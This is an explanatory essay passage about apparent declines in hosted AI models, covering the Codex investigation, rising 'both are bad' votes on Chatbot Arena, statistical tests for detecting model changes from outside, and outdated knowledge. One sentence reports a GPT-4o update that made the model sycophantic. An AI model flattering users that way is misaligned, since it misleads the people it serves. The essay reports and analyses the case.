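In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team did find that results were slightly worse on some older hardware and that performance fell each time Codex replaced a long conversation with a summary. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, had also produced sequences that were unusual for the model, causing it to switch languages mid-answer.

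The team also found that users' set-ups had become more complex, with more external tools connected, so some of the complaints may have come from people using Codex in harder conditions.

People can also judge the same answers more harshly over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. They followed pairs of models that had not changed.

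For the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, according to *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The data cover more than 1.2 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Returning voters became harsher by about 1.9 points a month, and newcomers were harsher than those a year earlier. Across the whole site, the share rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because better models kept arriving as voters' standards rose.

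Measured changes in the prompts, the website and the way it served the models didn't explain the trend, though unmeasured changes in what people asked could have contributed. A slow rise in complaints is weak evidence that a model has got worse, because people's standards may have changed. A sudden rise, like the one on 29 August 2025, is harder to explain that way and gives engineers a date to investigate.

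### Testing a hosted model from outside

A customer who suspects that a model has changed usually can't inspect its weights or the provider's software, and an official notice may not make clear whether it has. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on the company's status page, initially gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could mean slow responses or errors as well as worse answers.

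One option is to compare two sets of answers to the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) compares answers from a hosted service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. A customer could instead use answers saved in March as the trusted set. The test uses MMD, the measure described earlier for comparing old and new inputs, with similarity based on the text itself. A simple similarity measure counts the positions where two answers have the same token. For example, "The driver was fined" and "The driver was hurt" match in three of four positions.

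This test needs only the model's answers, so it is practical for closed services. The measure of similarity affects what the test can find. If one answer begins with an extra word, everything after it shifts by one position and may no longer match, even though the meaning is the same. More general measures can detect any difference given enough samples, but *Model Equality Testing* warns that they may have little power (the chance of detecting a real change) when samples are few.

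*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the method on smaller models whose weights had been rounded to save memory and computation. The test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which means it usually flagged a rounded model about 5% of the time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged model about as often, so in most cases the test could hardly detect the rounding. Answers from the same model could also differ substantially when different software ran it, so a positive result may come from a harmless difference between two hosting systems.

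A provider may also send only some requests to a different model. If q is that share, then

MMD²(original, mixture) = q² × MMD²(original, replacement)

When 20% of requests go to the replacement, the signal is 4% as large as it would be if all of them did, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to find it. In the first of Anthropic's faults the share was 0.8%, which would make the signal less than a ten-thousandth of its full size.

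Newer tests use token probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues, in which the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a copy of the model on their own computer. The auditor scores all 101 answers with the local model's probabilities and records where the service's answer ranks. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so about 10% of the service's answers should fall in the lowest tenth. If 30% do over many prompts, the two models probably differ.

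For 200 prompts, this takes only 200 paid requests but 20,000 local answers. The auditor also needs the weights of the reference model, which rules out most commercial models. A stricter approach fixes the random numbers used to choose tokens, so the auditor can check each of the service's choices instead of comparing overall patterns. This requires the provider to share or accept the random seed, the number from which the random numbers are generated.

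All these tests detect a difference without showing whether it is an improvement. They also miss changes outside the service the auditor tests. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in 2026 didn't affect its API, the service through which developers' programs use the model, so testing the API would have found nothing wrong.

### When the world moves on

A model can become less useful even when nothing about the service changes. The research on knowledge cutoffs showed that models are worse at predicting news from after their training data ends.

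A model can still give good answers about text it predicts poorly. For example, a report of a recent football match may be hard to predict because the players are new, but a model could summarise it well if a user pasted it in. Questions whose correct answer has changed are more dangerous, because the model may have learned the old answer thoroughly and have nothing to indicate that it is out of date.

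Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, can supply new facts without retraining. If this year's tax thresholds are on a government website, the model doesn't need to have learned them. But the system has to search, find the current page instead of an old copy, and use what it finds. Even with the right document, a model can answer wrongly, as Llama 3 8B sometimes did in the abstention research.

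A search system can also stop working when its model changes. In the multi-step search task, GPT-3.5's June version failed to find information that the March version had found, and its overall score fell by almost nine points while GPT-4's rose.

Retraining on newer text updates the model's own knowledge, but the provider may change other things at the same time. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic also included newer data, so a customer who wanted current knowledge would have received a different personality as well.

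### What a single long project can show

Few experiments follow one person and one model for months, so a detailed record of a long project can reveal problems that shorter tests miss. Suppose a writer works on a book with a reasoning model for two months and comes to feel that the model is increasingly determining the book's direction. Dated transcripts could show whether a term's meaning changed between the second chapter and the ninth, and whether the writer or the model introduced the change.

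The same transcripts couldn't show how often this happens to other writers. They would also be weak evidence about the cause, because over two months the draft gets longer, the writer may become tired or more trusting, and the provider may update the model. Deciding who controlled a particular choice takes judgement, and a writer who already suspects a loss of control may see it in ambiguous cases. If the writer invents a formula for control and fits it to these conversations, the formula describes this project and needs testing on others.

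Better records would help separate some of the causes. The writer could record the model version and repeat an early prompt in a new session each week. If those answers stayed much the same while answers in the main conversation drifted, a model update would be unlikely to be the cause, and the accumulated text or the writer's own messages would be more likely. Another reader could judge who made each decision without knowing which week a passage came from.
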